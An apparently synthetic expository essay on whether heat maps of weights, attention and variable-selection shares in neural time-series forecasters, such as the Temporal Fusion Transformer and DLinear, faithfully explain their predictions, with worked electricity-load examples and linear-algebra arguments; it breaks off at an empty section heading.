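# Whether pictures of learned weights explain how neural forecasters make predictions

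## What is plotted, and what would make it a trustworthy explanation

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at regular intervals, such as a share price at each day's close or a river level every hour. Forecasting is the task of estimating the values that come next. It works because values in a series depend on earlier ones, and because many series repeat on a fixed cycle, which statisticians call seasonality. Older methods write this dependence out in full. Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, give the classic case, the autoregressive model, in which the next value is a weighted sum of the last $p$ values plus noise:

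$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i \, y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

Anyone can read such a model by looking at its few coefficients. A neural forecaster does the same job with thousands or even billions of them, usually with nonlinear steps between input and output, so nobody can read it this way. Papers on neural forecasting therefore often show some of the numbers inside the network as a heat map, a grid in which brighter cells stand for larger numbers, and present it as a view of how the model predicts.

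As a running example, suppose a utility records a city's electricity load every hour, in megawatts, and at midnight on Sunday wants to predict the load for each hour of Monday. Its forecaster takes the last 96 readings, Thursday through Sunday, and returns 24 numbers. The 96 hours are the look-back window and the 24 hours are the horizon. Training has already adjusted the model's coefficients on many past windows until its predictions came close to the loads that followed, and the coefficients no longer change. The 96-hour window contains no earlier Monday, so to account for the difference between Sundays and working days, the model would have to use the shape of the four days in the window or a separate calendar input.

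### The objects in the plots

The simplest forecaster of this kind is a single matrix, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, put forward as a baseline for larger models. With a constant added for each predicted hour, it is

$$\hat{y} = Wx + b$$

where $x$ holds the 96 readings and $\hat{y}$ the 24 predictions. $W$ has 24 rows and 96 columns, so 2,304 coefficients, and row $i$ lists how much each past reading counts towards hour $i$ of Monday. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TSMixer*, work out an ideal case. If load repeated exactly every 24 hours, a perfect $W$ would need only one 1 in each row, in the column for the same hour of Sunday, and zeros everywhere else. The heat map would show a single diagonal line across Sunday's columns.

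A convolutional filter is a short set of learned coefficients that the model slides along the series. In its simplest form, for a single series, it computes

$$h_t = A\left(\sum_{\tau=0}^{k} w_\tau \, x_{t-\tau}\right)$$

where $A$ is a fixed function, often a nonlinear one. A filter with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = -1$, for instance, takes the change in load from one hour to the next, and it does so with the same two coefficients at every hour. Lim and Zohren (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, point out that one such layer without the nonlinearity is just an autoregressive model again.

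Attention, the central operation of the Transformer family of networks, combines positions in a sequence. A position may be one hour or a patch of several. From the content of each position the model computes three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then

$$\alpha_{t\tau} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_\tau / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_t = \sum_\tau \alpha_{t\tau} v_\tau$$

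where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The step on the left is the softmax: it turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share $\alpha_{t\tau}$ is the attention weight, and an attention map is the grid of all of them, with a row for each position that receives an update. Most models run several attention operations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own grid.

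Suppose the utility also supplies the temperature and the hour of the day. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecaster from Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, and a frequent source of such plots, gives each input variable a share at each time step:

$$v_t = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\big), \qquad \tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)} \, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

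Here $v_t$ (unrelated to the value vectors above) is a list of shares called the variable-selection weights, $\Xi_t$ stacks the encoded variables at hour $t$, $c_s$ encodes unchanging facts such as which customer the series belongs to, and GRN is a small gated network. The vector $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$ is variable $j$ after its own further processing. A paper might report that temperature received a weight of 0.5 and hour of day 0.3.

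The last object is the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several subnetworks, the experts, and sends each input to some of them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, write the output as

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ its router weight. In the plain version $G(x) = \text{softmax}(x W_g)$, with $W_g$ a learned matrix. Most large models keep only the $K$ highest-scoring experts and set the other weights to zero, and the order of operations affects what a printed number means. Take four experts with softmax shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and let $K$ be 2. Ortigossa and Segal (2026), in *Seg-MoE*, a forecaster that routes whole stretches of time steps together, apply the softmax first and then select, so the surviving weights stay at 0.4 and 0.3. Shazeer and colleagues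 select first, which (leaving aside the random noise they add to the scores) would give 0.57 and 0.43 for the same inputs.

Papers tend to call all of these numbers "weights", but only some are learned parameters. Training sets the entries of $W$ and the coefficients of a filter, which then stay the same whether the model is forecasting a mild day in May or a January cold snap. Attention weights, variable-selection weights and router weights are input-dependent, meaning that the trained model computes them again for every window. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) also uses the term "input-dependent" for the weights a router assigns. In these cases, training sets the parameters that produce the weights, such as the matrices that turn an hour's content into queries and keys. An attention map therefore does not show learned weights, even if its caption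 suggests that it does.

To find out what attention contributed to accuracy, Lim and colleagues trained a variant of their model in which a matrix of ordinary trainable parameters replaced the attention matrix. Both matrices occupy the same place in the network and can be plotted as grids of the same shape. But the variant's matrix is fixed after training, whereas the original model computes a new one for every window, so anyone plotting it has to choose a window or a way to average over many. For variable-selection weights, Lim and colleagues report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles over the whole test set.

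### Four claims in one bright stripe

A map for the utility's model might show a bright stripe 24 hours before each target hour. Readers can take that stripe to support quite different claims, and evidence that would settle one may be useless for another.

They may conclude that load in this city follows a daily cycle. This is a claim about the data, and they can check it without a forecaster, for example by computing the autocorrelation of the series at a lag of 24 hours, $\rho_{24} = \text{Cov}(y_t, y_{t-24}) / \text{Var}(y_t)$, which measures how closely each reading tracks the one a day earlier. A cycle in the data also doesn't show how a model uses it. If load repeated exactly every day, a matrix with its diagonal line across Saturday's columns would forecast Monday as perfectly as one with the line across Sunday's, so two models could fit the same data equally well and have different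 heat maps.

They may instead conclude that Sunday's reading at 18:00 moved the prediction for 18:00 on Monday. This claim is about one forecast by one model, and they can check it by changing that reading, running the same trained model again and comparing the results. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows why the two claims need separate treatment, since an explanation that suits one person can mislead another. A bank customer whom a model has turned down for a loan wants to know what that model responded to. A biologist who fits a model to gene measurements cares much more about the process behind the data than about the model, and so wants credit to go to every gene that carries the relevant information, including genes that the fitted model ignored.

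A third reading is that a particular part of the model, such as an attention head or an expert, handles the daily cycle. Testing this requires intervening inside the network, by switching the expert off or replacing its output, and measuring how the evening forecasts change. Observing that expert 3 receives a high router weight every evening is not enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why for language models, using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From bottom to top, the rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. According to the paper, even a successful intervention shows only that removing the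 part changes the output on the inputs tested, not whether other parts matter as much or whether the effect would hold on new inputs.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that counterfactual claims about a model's internals are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This is less of a problem for a forecaster's raw inputs, because the utility can change one reading, rerun Monday's forecast and compare the predictions. The plain linear map doesn't require a rerun, because the coefficient gives the effect directly. If the coefficient is 0.6, raising the reading by 1 megawatt raises the prediction by 0.6.

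The most ambitious conclusion is about causes in the world. Suppose the utility sends out appeals to save power whenever load runs high, and the forecaster receives the record of appeals as an input. The model may well learn that appeals go with high load. Deleting the appeals from the input then lowers the forecast, which is a correct finding about the model, but if the utility stopped sending them, load would, if anything, rise. Lim and Zohren describe the general problem as time-dependent confounding, in which people choose their actions in response to the quantity those actions affect. Testing a claim about causes in the world takes an experiment on the grid or a statistical method that adjusts for this confounding, and studying the network's internals can't replace either.

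Authors do not always say which claim they are making. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, use one picture to claim both that the coefficients of their linear models directly reveal how the model works and that they can also reveal characteristics of the data. Whether the picture explains a prediction depends on the claims about inputs and about parts.

### Faithful, plausible, and how to test the difference

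*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the terms that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The stripe at 24 hours is highly plausible because grid engineers know that load has a daily cycle. But it would look just as convincing if the model had based most of its forecast on the last three hours of Sunday.

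They therefore argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only compare the picture with their own idea of what the model should do. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though every one would be false as an explanation of the model's prediction. In their view, the claim that a model is interpretable by design also needs testing. Their example is attention, whose value as an explanation researchers on language classifiers have disputed since 2019.

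Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap between it and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than require perfection. A heat map might be a fair guide on ordinary weekdays and a poor one on public holidays. Heat maps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out this assumption without endorsing it. A forecaster that responds to Saturday's load only when Sunday was unusually cold breaks it, and a map with one number for each hour cannot show that combination.

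To test a map one needs something to compare it with, and that is usually an attribution. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a local attribution as a score for each input that expresses its contribution to a single prediction. "Contribution" is the slippery word there, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remark that the field has no agreed definition. One option is the gradient, the rate at which the forecast changes as an input changes. Another is to remove the input and record how far the forecast moves. A third is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory:

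$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R) \right]$$

The formula averages the change in the expected forecast $v$ when input $i$ is revealed to the model, over every possible order $R$ of revealing the $M$ inputs one at a time. $S^R$ is the set of inputs revealed before $i$. The user still has to decide what to assume about the inputs not yet revealed. If they are assumed to vary independently of the revealed inputs, the result is true to the model in the sense of Chen, Janizek and colleagues. If they are assumed to follow the correlations in the data, an input that the model never uses can receive credit.

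These options can give different rankings even for a linear map. Suppose that in the forecast for 18:00 on Monday, the coefficient is 0.6 on Sunday's 18:00 reading and 0.2 on the latest reading. Suppose also that Sunday's 18:00 reading was 20 megawatts above its average and the latest reading was 100 above. The gradients are the coefficients, so Sunday's 18:00 reading ranks first. The Shapley value that is true to the model is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the distance of the reading from its average. This is 12 megawatts for Sunday's 18:00 reading and 20 for the latest, so the latest ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the forecast is to each reading, while the Shapley value measures how much each reading moved this forecast away from the usual level.

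The erasure test works more directly. Remove the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turn this into two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and $r$ the part of the input that the explanation selects. Then

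$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the selected part. High comprehensiveness is good news for the explanation, since the model lost confidence without those inputs. For sufficiency a low value is the good one: the selected inputs alone nearly reproduce the original output. When an explanation gives a graded score to every input, as a heat map does, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of inputs and average the results. For the utility's window that means roughly the top 1, 5, 10, 19 and 48 hours. They also compute the scores for a random ranking, because a figure on its own says little.

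A forecaster has no class probability, so the natural substitute in these scores is the absolute change in the forecast, $|f(x) - f(x \setminus r)|$ and $|f(x) - f(r)|$, for one hour of the horizon or averaged over all 24. The change is absolute because a load forecast, unlike confidence in a class, can reasonably move either way. In the linear example, a map of the coefficients would rank Sunday at 18:00 highest, but setting that reading to its average would move the forecast by 12 megawatts, while setting the latest reading, which ranks lower on the map, to its average would move it by 20.

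An hour can't be deleted from the input the way a word can be deleted from a sentence, because the matrix $W$ expects 96 numbers. Something must fill the gap. A zero represents an hour in which the city used no electricity. An average is less extreme but can still produce a day unlike any in the training data, an objection that critics also raise against Shapley values that are true to the model. Interpolating from the neighbouring hours keeps the day realistic but restores most of the information that the test was meant to remove, so an hour on which the model relies heavily may look unimportant. Two teams that test the same map of the same model with different fillers can therefore reach different conclusions.

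## Case evidence: the plots in forecasting papers and how readers take them

Forecasting papers that print weight maps often don't include an erasure test, which replaces inputs with filler values to see how the forecast changes. Instead, the researchers train a model, plot its internal weights and compare the plot with what specialists already know about the series. If the weights peak where a grid engineer or a shop manager would expect, they take this as a sign that the model has learned something sensible and that the plot shows what it learned. Lim and colleagues did this for the Temporal Fusion Transformer in 2019, and later users of the model have made the same kinds of plots with data on rivers and buildings.

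### The Temporal Fusion Transformer and its authors' readings

At each hour, the model's variable-selection step merges the encoded inputs into one vector, weighting each by its share. The merged vectors then pass through an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the series in order and carries a memory from hour to hour. An attention layer combines the results across the window. Gates can shut off the LSTM or the attention layer, in which case the signal bypasses it through a skip connection.

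The attention layer differs from the usual one. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head makes its own value vectors. Two heads can each put a weight of 0.3 on Sunday at 18:00 and take quite different information from it, so an average of their maps mixes unlike quantities. Lim and colleagues recognised that weights from such heads would not indicate importance, and gave all $m_H$ heads one value matrix $W_V$:

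$$\tilde{H} = \left\{ \frac{1}{m_H} \sum_{h=1}^{m_H} A\big(QW_Q^{(h)}, KW_K^{(h)}\big) \right\} V W_V$$

Here $A$ is the softmax of query-key matches. The braces hold a single matrix of averaged attention weights, which multiplies a single set of value vectors, so one map shows exactly how this layer mixes those vectors. The model has only one such layer, to keep it explainable.

They plotted both kinds of weight for four datasets. The figures in brackets are median variable-selection weights over the test set.

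| Data | Look-back and horizon | Largest past inputs | Largest future inputs | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 370 customers | 168 and 24 hours | hour of day (0.462), power usage (0.359) | hour of day (0.738) | daily peaks |
| Traffic, 440 freeways | 168 and 24 hours | road occupancy (0.473), hour of day (0.296) | hour of day (0.781) | daily peaks |
| Grocery sales, about 130,000 product-store pairs | 90 and 30 days | past sales (0.324), national holiday (0.138) | national holiday (0.220), promotion (0.170) | weak weekly peaks, most weight on the last few days |
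| Stock index volatility | 252 and 5 trading days | past volatility (0.647), daily returns (0.158) | day of month (0.635) | even |

Lim and colleagues interpret these numbers as influence. They write that promotions and national holidays have the greatest influence on sales forecasts in the retail data, in line with higher spending at those times. They interpret the daily peaks as seasonality that the model learned without being explicitly programmed to. They say the even attention on volatility resembles a moving average and could help smooth out noise. They suggest that the large weight on day of month may reflect a known turn-of-the-month effect in stock markets. However, that weight had a 10th percentile of 0.069 and a 90th percentile of 0.913, so the median describes few individual forecasts.

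Some of the numbers can mislead readers. The electricity and traffic datasets each have one static input, the identifier of the customer or road. Its weight is 1.000 at every percentile because a softmax over one item always returns 1, whether or not the model uses the identifier. These weights rank inputs within a group but do not measure how much the group matters. The two kinds of plot can also suggest different conclusions. In the retail data, the attention map has weekly peaks, which suggest that the weekday matters to the model, but day of week received a median weight of only 0.007 among the past inputs and 0.065 among the future ones, which suggests that it hardly matters.

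For the S&P 500 index, Lim and colleagues also measured how far the attention pattern on each date strayed from its average. For two lists of shares $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$\kappa(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}}$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. Averaged over the horizon, it passed their threshold of 0.3 around periods of high volatility such as the 2008 financial crisis. They computed this on the training period, 2001 to 2015.

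The researchers' controls tested accuracy. When they replaced the input-dependent selection weights with fixed trainable coefficients and retrained the model, the error on the forecast of the 90th percentile rose by about 4 per cent on average. On the electricity data, replacing the LSTM with a plain encoding of position slightly improved the median forecast. Attention was more important there, which they connect with the strong daily cycle. This is the closest they come to corroborating a plot, but it compares separately trained models and does not show whether an input with a weight of 0.46 moved any forecast more than one with a weight of 0.36.

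### Rivers, a university building and a single window

In *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025) applied the model to river flow in 531 US catchments. They trained ten copies from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The inputs included rainfall, solar radiation, temperature and vapour pressure, each taken from three weather datasets, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS. In box plots of the selection weights over the ten-year test period, rainfall received the most weight. Among the rainfall inputs, Daymet's received the most and NLDAS's the least, while for solar radiation NLDAS's received the most. Rasiya Koya and Roy write in the body of the paper that Daymet "might" hold the more reliable rainfall data, but in their conclusion they write that the model identifies Daymet as a reliable source.

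That claim about rainfall records is inferred from softmax weights inside a network. The three datasets describe the same rain over the same catchments, so a model can get much the same information from any of them, and the softmax means that more weight on one leaves less for the others. A higher weight on Daymet may reflect its quality, but it could also be an accident of training. The paper doesn't compare the rankings from the ten copies of the model, which would have been an easy way to check. It also doesn't retrain the model without Daymet, although the earlier LSTM study it uses as a benchmark had trained models on every combination of the three datasets.

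They supported their reading of the attention plots better. The attention scores were more widely spread for recent months and for the same months in earlier years, and they took this to mean that the model was learning from distant seasons. They also trained models on longer histories. The LSTM's accuracy hardly changed, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer's improved with up to four years of history and then fell at five, which they attributed to having fewer training sequences. These results support the general claim that the Temporal Fusion Transformer benefits from distant data, but they don't test whether the months with high attention scores are the ones that help.

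In *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) studied a problem close to the utility's: forecasting the hourly load of one building at the University of Palermo. Their model used 168 hours of data to predict the next 24, and they averaged its selection weights over a test year. Past load had the highest weight, and solar irradiance had the highest among the weather variables. As a control, they removed inputs one after another, starting with the lowest weight and always keeping the calendar variables, and retrained the model each time. The error jumped only when they removed past load, rather than growing in proportion to the weight removed. They conclude that a model with just past load and the calendar variables might do about as well as the full one.

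A retrained model can make up for a missing input, for instance by inferring the season from the month instead of the sunshine, so this experiment can't show which inputs the original model used. But it is evidence against reading the weights as a measure of how much accuracy depends on each input. Nicola and colleagues note that earlier work on energy consumption also found that built-in importance scores conflicted with scores from shuffling an input's values.

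Nicola and colleagues' attention plots, averaged over forecasts that start at midnight, have a peak every day. The peaks stay at about 11:00 to 12:00 whether the model is forecasting 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours ahead, so the plots do not fit the obvious explanation that the model attends to the same hour on previous days. The researchers suggest instead that attention estimates the height of the midday peak and that later layers adapt that estimate to each hour. They support this with a second plot, for Sundays, but do not test it with an intervention.

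They also reused the distance measure to mark the top 15 per cent of days as atypical. These days largely coincided, by eye, with holidays, university breaks and exam weeks. The load is also unusual at such times, and they did not check whether a distance computed directly from the load would pick out the same days. Unusual attention did not guarantee a good forecast. The model had no holiday input and did worse than its yearly average on 32 of 52 holidays. When they added one, the number fell to 15.

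Leppich, Stenger and colleagues (2025) illustrate TSRM, a forecaster built from convolutions and attention, with a single window of 96 readings from a dataset on electricity transformers. They map the attention of three layers back onto the series and highlight only the time steps above 0.85 on a normalised scale. To them, the first layer seems to favour high and low points, and the later layers seem to favour repeated patterns and the last reading before the forecast. They ran no control. They warn in an appendix that the picture "cannot be taken as evidence of true explainability", but their introduction lists interpretability among the contributions.

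### From papers to software

Most people who use these plots will make them with existing software. Darts, an open-source forecasting library, has an explainer that averages the selection weights over time steps and plots them as "Variable importance in %". PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.temporal_fusion_transformer._tft* shows that the library, which Nicola and colleagues used, labels the same kind of chart "Importance in %". Both libraries label a variable's share in a weighted sum as its importance, but neither plotting routine changes an input and reruns the model.

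Plotting defaults also affect what readers see. PyTorch Forecasting plots attention for the first predicted step unless the user asks for another, so an engineer worried about Monday's evening peak would see the plot for just after midnight. Averaging over time can hide an input that matters briefly. If a variable has a weight of 0.9 in 4 of the 96 hours and 0.02 in the rest, its bar shows an average of less than 6 per cent. Darts sums attention across heads, while PyTorch Forecasting averages it, so the heights of their curves are not comparable. In commercial software, MathWorks' *Interpretable Time Series Forecasting Using a Temporal Fusion Transformer*, an example for MATLAB users since 2025, likewise presents the weights as insight into the importance of time steps and features.

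Two of the model's creators, Arik and Pfister (2021), write in Google's announcement of the model, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, that such plots can build users' trust "because the output confirms expected known patterns". They add that the model has helped retail and logistics companies forecast demand.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heat maps give people well-founded trust in image recognition. They divided 180 people from a university's psychology pool, none with a background in the technology, into nine groups and showed them a network's predictions on photographs of birds. One group got no explanation, five got heat maps, and three got other kinds of explanation, such as a description of what would have to change in the image for the network to give a different answer. The participants then judged which images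 the network would get right and which it would get wrong. The groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation, while two of the three groups with other explanations did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

Akula and Zhu's experiment supports a narrower conclusion about forecasting than their title suggests. They use "attention" for maps that other methods, such as gradients, produce from an image classifier, and none of these maps plots attention weights. They also chose image recognition because they took such maps to be faithful there. Their result is therefore about whether laypeople can use a heat map, and the engineers who work with a load forecaster are not laypeople. The result is still a reason to measure trust instead of assuming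 it.

### What agreement with a known pattern can show

Attention weights on a series with a daily cycle tend to repeat daily whatever the model does with them, so the pattern that Arik and Pfister offer as grounds for trust is weak evidence about the model. Keys are computed from the content of each position. Friday, Saturday and Sunday at 18:00 share the same hour-of-day input and have similar loads, so their keys are similar and any given query assigns them similar weights. The LSTM's memory can blur this repetition, but training isn't needed to produce it, and it would remain even if later layers discarded the attention output.

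Plots are more useful when they show something unexpected. If the utility's model gave nearly all its weight to a counter of hours since the start of the data, an engineer would have good reason to suspect a fault before using it to forecast next year's load. Lim and colleagues suggest that attention peaks at the far end of the look-back window are a reason to try a longer one, and a developer can check that by retraining the model and comparing errors. The fixed midday peaks in Palermo led to a hypothesis that nobody would have formed from the load curve alone. In each case, the researcher can use the plot to decide what to investigate, but needs a different experiment to find the answer.

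The design of the Temporal Fusion Transformer provides a serious defence of its weight plots. Few other plots of input-dependent weights have as much support from how the model is built. The selection weights scale each variable's vector before the model merges them. Everything downstream receives the merged vector, so a time-varying input with a weight near zero has almost no direct way through the model at that hour. The model also normalises each variable's vector before weighting it, which limits the chance that a small share of a very large vector outweighs a large share of a small one.

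Even so, temperature could have a share of 0.02 and still alter the forecast by shifting weight between the other variables, because the network that computes the shares takes all the variables as input. Attention weights limit influence even less. Sunday's last reading can reach Monday's forecast through the LSTM's memory and the skip connections even when its attention weight is zero. A large share shows only that a vector entered the sum, since later layers may amplify some of its components and discard the rest. Finding out whether a weight of 0.5 on temperature means more influence than 0.3 on hour of day requires changing the inputs, and researchers have since run such tests on this architecture.

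## Mathematical evidence: linear maps and filters

Linear forecasters are the best case for reading weights. They compute $\hat{y} = Wx + b$, so $W$ and $b$ are enough to reproduce every forecast from its input. No later layers can amplify or discard a weight's effect, as they can in the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Heat maps of a linear model's weights can still mislead, and algebra is enough to show how.

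### DLinear's plots

Zeng and colleagues did not print the single matrix $W$. They printed the weights of DLinear, a variant that first splits the window in two. A moving average over 25 steps gives the trend, and subtracting the trend from the readings gives the remainder. Each part has its own matrix, and the model adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = W_s (I - M)x + W_t M x + b$$

The matrix $M$ computes the moving average, with the ends of the window padded so that the trend is as long as the window. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

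The clearest plot comes from a dataset of hourly occupancy rates on San Francisco freeways. The last reading in the 96-hour window has large coefficients in the forecasts for every multiple of 24 hours ahead, up to 720. They are larger still at whole weeks (168, 336, 504 and 672 hours). Zeng and colleagues infer that traffic has a daily and a weekly cycle. A 96-hour window can't contain two readings a week apart, so the weekly pattern appears across the forecast hours, in how much weight each forecast gives to the same reading. On exchange rates they found no clear pattern, except that the trend matrix had larger coefficients towards the end of the window. They take this to mean that recent values contribute more to the prediction.

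For these plots, every coefficient started training at $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the window, instead of at a random value. The stated reason was to get smooth weights with a clear pattern. This choice affects what a reader can conclude from the plots.

### What training leaves alone

Take one row $w$ of a linear forecaster's matrix, stack the $n$ training windows as the rows of a matrix $X$, and put the loads that followed in $y$. To reduce the mean squared error, plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ repeats the update

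$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{2\eta}{n} X^\top (Xw - y)$$

Each update is a weighted sum of training windows, whatever the errors $Xw - y$ are. If some combination of readings, $u \cdot x$, is zero in every window, then every update has no component along $u$, and $u \cdot w$ keeps its starting value throughout training.

If the utility trains on many customers, each with a daily load curve that repeats exactly, readings 24 hours apart are always equal. The 96 readings then contain only 24 independent numbers, so training never changes a row of coefficients in 72 of its 96 possible directions. If every coefficient starts at 1/96, the row for 18:00 on Monday ends with 0.25 on each of the four earlier 18:00 readings and zero elsewhere, and the heat map shows four clean diagonal lines. If the coefficients start at random values, the four for 18:00 still add up to 1 and the four for any other hour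 add up to 0, but the coefficients within each set of four keep their initial differences. That heat map looks like noise with some faint lines. The two models make identical forecasts for these customers, and their forecasts would differ only if a customer had an unusual day.

No real series repeats exactly, but some combinations of readings vary far less than others. Along a direction in which the inputs have mean square $\lambda$ (an eigenvector of $X^\top X / n$), each training step multiplies the distance to the best value by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. Suppose a step closes 1 per cent of the gap in one direction, and $\lambda$ is a thousand times smaller in another. After 1,000 steps, less than 0.01 per cent of the gap remains in the first direction and 99 per cent in the second. Load changes slowly, so differences between neighbouring hours vary much less than the overall level. Training therefore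 settles the fine texture of a heat map last, and it often ends early. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey of small forecasters, describes it as standard practice to stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving.

An advantage of the uniform start is that all coefficients begin equal, so any difference between two cells of the map must have come from training. After a random start, the difference might be left over from the starting values. But even with a uniform start, two cells may look equal only because the readings can't be told apart in the data, and a smooth map then partly shows the starting values.

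Most forecasters train with Adam, as Ait Yahia and colleagues also report, and the argument is only approximate for Adam. Adam divides each coefficient's step by a running measure of the size of that coefficient's gradients, so its updates are no longer sums of training windows. If the first of two inputs is always exactly twice the second, plain gradient descent moves their coefficients in the ratio 2 to 1 and never changes $w_1 - 2w_2$. Adam moves both by about the same amount, so this combination drifts. The drift doesn't affect training forecasts either, so the optimiser, not the data, determines what the map shows in that direction.

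### One forecast, many pairs of maps

DLinear has a further problem that more data can't cure. Collecting the terms in $x$ gives the effective matrix, the single matrix that the model applies to its input:

$$A = W_s(I - M) + W_t M$$

Take any matrix $N$ of the same shape as $W_s$, add $NM$ to $W_s$ and subtract $N(I - M)$ from $W_t$. The effective matrix changes by

$$NM(I - M) - N(I - M)M = N(M - M^2) - N(M - M^2) = 0$$

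Both heat maps change, but the forecast for every possible input stays the same. The utility's DLinear would use 4,608 coefficients in its two matrices to describe a linear map that needs 2,304.

Two DLinear models can make identical forecasts even when their trend maps put all their weight on different positions. For example, consider a window of two readings where the trend is their average and the effective coefficients are 0.2 on the older reading and 0.6 on the newer. One model with these coefficients has remainder weights $(0, 0.4)$ and trend weights $(0, 0.8)$, so its trend map puts all its weight on the newer position. Another has the same remainder weights but trend weights $(0.8, 0)$, which put all the weight on the older position.

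In the exchange-rate plot, larger coefficients near the end of the trend matrix therefore do not establish that recent values contribute more, because an equivalent model could have a trend matrix without that pattern. By the same argument as before, plain gradient descent never moves along these equivalent directions, so the starting values determine which of the equivalent pairs of maps training produces. Each column of $W_t$ also multiplies an average of up to 25 readings, not the single reading at that position. Finding out whether the model gives more weight to recent exchange rates requires plotting $A$.

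The matrix $A$ and the constant $b$ are easy to recover from a trained model. In *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, Toner and Darlow (2024) first feed the model a window of zeros, and its output is $b$. They then feed it windows with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and subtract $b$ from each output to get one column of $A$. This takes 97 runs for the utility's model. The method works for any forecaster of the form $Ax + b$, however many branches it has.

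The extraction is useful even for a model with a single matrix, such as NLinear, another variant from Zeng and colleagues. NLinear subtracts the last reading from the whole window, applies its matrix and adds the last reading back. After the subtraction the last input is always zero, so its coefficient in the printed matrix has no effect. That coefficient also has zero gradient, so without a separate penalty on large weights it stays at its starting value, even under Adam. The effective coefficient on the last reading is 1 minus the sum of the others. If the other 95 add up to 0.7, the last reading's effective coefficient is 0.3, regardless of the colour of its cell in the plot.

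### The effective matrix is much more stable

Toner and Darlow prove that DLinear can represent the same forecasts as an unconstrained linear map. It can reproduce any matrix $A$ by using $A$ in both branches. They prove the same for FITS, which converts the window into frequencies, applies a linear map to them and converts the result back, provided that FITS discards no frequencies and the horizon is at most two steps longer than the window. Ait Yahia and colleagues point out that splitting the input in DLinear still changes how training proceeds and which solutions it tends to reach, but not what the model can express.

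Fitting a linear map by least squares is a convex problem, with no separate valleys in which different models could get stuck. If the training windows also vary in every direction, it has exactly one best solution:

$$A = \text{Cov}(y, x)\,\text{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

Toner and Darlow tested whether trained models reach the closed-form solution. They trained four variants for 50 passes over a dataset of hourly readings from electricity transformers, with a window of 720 hours and a horizon of 336. All four normalised each window before the linear step. Three used the window's mean and spread, and NLinear used its last value. The extracted matrices looked nearly identical to each other and to the closed-form solution, which they approached at different speeds during training. The constants $b$ agreed less well. FITS learned much smaller ones because its frequency conversion slows their training.

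They also compared forecast errors on eight datasets with four horizons each, and the closed-form solution had lower error in 23 of the 32 settings. So a researcher who wants a heat map of a linear forecaster can often skip gradient descent and compute the matrix directly, without starting values or branches. If the windows don't vary in every direction, the solution isn't unique, and the software picks one by convention.

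These results are about the strongest case there is for weight plots. The effective matrix shows exactly how each reading changes each forecast, and differently built models have matching matrices. But the matrix is still poor evidence about the data because of the inverse in the formula.

### Correlated lags

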